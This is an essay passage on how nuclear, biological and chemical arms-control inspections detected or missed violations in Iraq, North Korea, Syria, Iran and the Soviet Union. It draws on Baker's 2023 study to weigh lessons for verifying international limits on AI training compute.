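During the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while a secret weapons program operated in buildings beside the ones they visited. Iraq's declaration was largely correct about the material it listed, but badly incomplete. The inspectors discovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

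The negotiators of these safeguards knowingly left the gap. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most countries could not build them, and doubted that states would accept inspectors who could go anywhere. Intelligence agencies failed to find Iraq's secret plants. An AI agreement that monitors declared data centers closely but leaves undeclared ones to intelligence agencies could fail in the same way.

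The opposite happened later in Iraq, where inspectors' visits could test a suspicion that distant observation had only strengthened. In February 2003, the United States showed the Security Council satellite photographs and intercepted conversations as evidence that Iraq still had banned weapons. Inspectors had returned the previous November and were visiting suspected sites, and in March the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later found no weapons stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

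### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in its laboratory and sent the samples for analysis.

Plutonium works as a kind of clock. One form of it, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14 years and turns into americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium that has already built up, so the amount that has formed since then gives the date:

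share of plutonium-241 decayed = 1 − 0.5^(years since separation ÷ 14)

About 5% of plutonium-241 decays in the first year and about 14% within three years, so inspectors could estimate when each sample had been separated by measuring how much had decayed. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium at once, every sample would have given the same date. Instead, the samples indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared.

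Inspectors could not find out how much more plutonium North Korea had produced than it had declared. American satellite photographs suggested that waste from plutonium production was at two undeclared sites, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it stopped producing plutonium, and inspectors stayed to confirm this. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

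The IAEA had discovered the false declaration within months, 14 years before the test. Training leaves no comparable residue on a chip, so an inspector arriving after a run would need logs or other records that somebody had decided to keep.

### The right to look elsewhere

After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA's members drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to the older agreements. A state that adopts it must declare more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state says it cannot provide access, it may offer a nearby location or another way to answer the inspectors' question.

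Inspectors can use the protocol to investigate suspicions, but those suspicions usually come from other sources. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on information from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers granted after the war.

Without the protocol, inspectors may get little access, as happened in Syria. Israel bombed a building there in 2007, and Syria allowed the IAEA only one visit, in 2008, after clearing the site. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor. It could still check Syria's explanations against other records. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the intended use as filtering acid.

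Baker knows of no state that has built a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the Additional Protocol. That may mean the protocol deters cheating, but it also means the system has rarely been tested. The IAEA is slow to declare a country free of undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

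### Remote monitoring in Iran

The Iran nuclear deal, a 2015 agreement between Iran and six other countries, is the closest precedent for remote checking. It limited Iran's enrichment of uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most power plants use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%.

Iran accepted three kinds of instrument that worked between visits:

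1. Electronic seals recorded when anyone opened them and passed this information to inspectors.
2. Cameras watched stored equipment and the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.
3. Online enrichment monitors measured the uranium gas as it flowed through a pipe. A detector measured radiation from the uranium-235, while the gas's pressure and temperature gave the total amount of uranium.

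enrichment = uranium-235 in the pipe ÷ all uranium in the pipe

Before the monitor, inspectors had to take samples and wait for laboratory results. The monitor gave a continuous reading, so even a brief rise would show.

These instruments still depended on inspectors, who had to install and service them, and the agreement described seals that reported their status "within nuclear sites". States have often insisted on limiting what such instruments transmit. Baker lists a ban on transmitting live video among the usual precautions against espionage. An instrument can therefore run continuously while its data stays on site until an inspector collects it.

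The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. It let the cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, saying it would hand them over only if the United States lifted sanctions. That June, an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and that camera's recording was missing afterward.

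In June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras and the online enrichment monitor at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. About 40 cameras required by ordinary safeguards stayed in place. Inspectors could still measure Iran's declared uranium, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made or where they were. The IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the centrifuges and could not restore it. An AI agreement would have the same problem if chip tracking broke down for a year or two.

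Visits still produced evidence that the remaining instruments did not. In January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, far above the declared 60%. Iran called this an unintended fluctuation.

Nuclear inspectors can also tolerate some delay. The 2015 Iran deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site, partly because uranium particles are very hard to remove. In 2003, Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found enriched uranium. In 24 days, the 10,000 chips in the earlier examples would perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the strictest proposed limit.

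### Access in Iran since the 2025 strikes

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. The agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets.

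Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but it has been unable to check Iran's since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Satellites can show vehicles and earthworks at the entrance to a tunnel, but not what is in the containers inside.

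Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, hitting nuclear facilities among other targets. In June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said a new deal between the United States and Iran gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). By October the agency had taken the matter to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), where Grossi asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

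In November 2026, inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Bushehr is among the least important sites to inspect because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's program.

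Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. The argument has some force because the bombing prevented the visit to Isfahan. But Iran had removed the cameras three years earlier, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out. Iran also wants assurances that what it tells the agency will stay confidential. Governments asked to reveal the locations of their data centers might likewise fear giving an enemy a list of targets.

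If inspectors returned, they could still find the lost uranium, weigh it, and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms they last verified. After a similar gap at a data center, recounting the chips would not show what they had computed in the meantime. In the 17 months from June 2025 to November 2026, 10,000 chips could have performed about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for 18 training runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

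### Biological weapons and a treaty without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, mandatory declarations or monitoring organization. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

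The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization founded in the early 1970s. The whole program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons, so photographs of the buildings could not show what they were used for.

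In April 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The question stayed open until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 the biologist Matthew Meselson led a team to the city, where they interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

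Foreign governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons program from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's institutes and fled to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and left suspicious but without proof. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had continued, and Russia agreed to more visits, but these stopped within a few years amid disputes over access to military sites.

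This is strong evidence that a ban without checks cannot reassure anyone, but weaker evidence that inspections would have caught the program. The United States rejected an inspection plan in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest companies. Both objections also apply to data centers.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody has requested

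The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty. The OPCW, the organization that implements it, verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, but it may cover sensitive equipment and can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

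By 2024, 27 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and the accused government may retaliate by requesting one too. The right to request an inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody knows whether a government with something to hide would let the inspectors in. The same problems could affect AI proposals that depend on short-notice visits to confirm suspicions.

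Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 the last of them had left the country for destruction. Inspectors then compared the declaration with samples, documents and interviews, and found contradictions. Of 26 questions they raised over the next decade, 19 were still open in early 2025.

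Syria had evidently kept some of its chemical weapons capability. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but inspectors gained freer access only after the government fell in December 2024. The OPCW then suspected that more than 100 sites were connected with chemical weapons, while the old government had declared 27.

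### Finding a violation and acting on it

Some of these violations continued because nobody had found them, and others because nobody could stop them.

| Violation | Who established it | Time until then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's secret nuclear program | Inspectors with special powers after a war | About 10 years | Inspectors dismantled it |
| Soviet biological weapons | A defector | About 15 years | Russia admitted it, then stopped visits |
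| North Korea's false declaration | IAEA inspectors | Months | A nuclear test 14 years later |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | American intelligence | About 5 years | The United States left the treaty |
| Syria's incomplete declaration | OPCW inspectors | About a year | Further attacks, and a loss of voting rights |

Iraq and the Soviet biological program were failures of detection. Better access would probably have helped in Iraq, where inspectors were already visiting the same sites. In the other three cases, outsiders had good evidence while they could still act on it, and more sensors would not have changed the outcome. But even the fastest discovery took months, longer than the 29-day training run in the earlier examples.

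The IAEA cannot impose penalties itself. It reports serious cases to the Security Council, and member states decide what to do. Baker notes that the agency does not need proof of a weapons program; an inability to verify compliance is enough. In theory, a state is "guilty until verified innocent", but in practice the agency usually waits for clearer evidence. If an AI agreement likewise treated refusing entry to inspectors as a breach, its members would still have to agree on a penalty, and the states most able to train large models include permanent members of the Security Council.

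### Baker's lessons for AI and the objections

Baker wrote the study in 2023, mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. It finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind: the Additional Protocol, the test-ban network, and the inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. Baker argues from this record that states have already overcome the three main political obstacles to checking AI chips.

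The first obstacle is secrecy, though nuclear states let foreign inspectors stand close to missiles and centrifuges, with precautions such as escorts and soft covers over warheads. The second is cost. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost about the same or less if the rules covered only large-scale training in data centers. The third is a lack of precedent. IAEA safeguards began with research reactors, then grew to cover all declared facilities and finally undeclared ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand easily.

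The last recommendation fits the history well. Governments strengthened nuclear safeguards because Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a weapon. But if they waited for a comparable failure before strengthening an AI agreement, that failure might already have done the damage the agreement was meant to prevent.

Baker acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison with nuclear weapons, including that AI training leaves no residue to sample. Nuclear inspectors have never had to establish what software was doing. Nuclear weapons had also proved dangerous before anyone negotiated over them, whereas some of the risks from AI were still speculative when Baker wrote. One difference favors AI verification, since far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can supply or process uranium.

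Few states seriously tested the strongest verification systems, so the record is less reassuring than a count of known failures suggests. Those systems also made exceptions for security. START I let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, because neither would accept restrictions that might leave its forces exposed. A government that considered its AI systems vital to its defense might insist on a similar exception, and could then close its data centers to inspectors when other governments were most worried about them.

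Baker showed that rivals could agree to intrusive inspections, but not that such agreements would last. The INF Treaty had already ended by 2023, New START has since expired, and inspectors cannot reach the most important sites in Iran. In all three cases, governments stopped allowing inspections even though the methods still worked.
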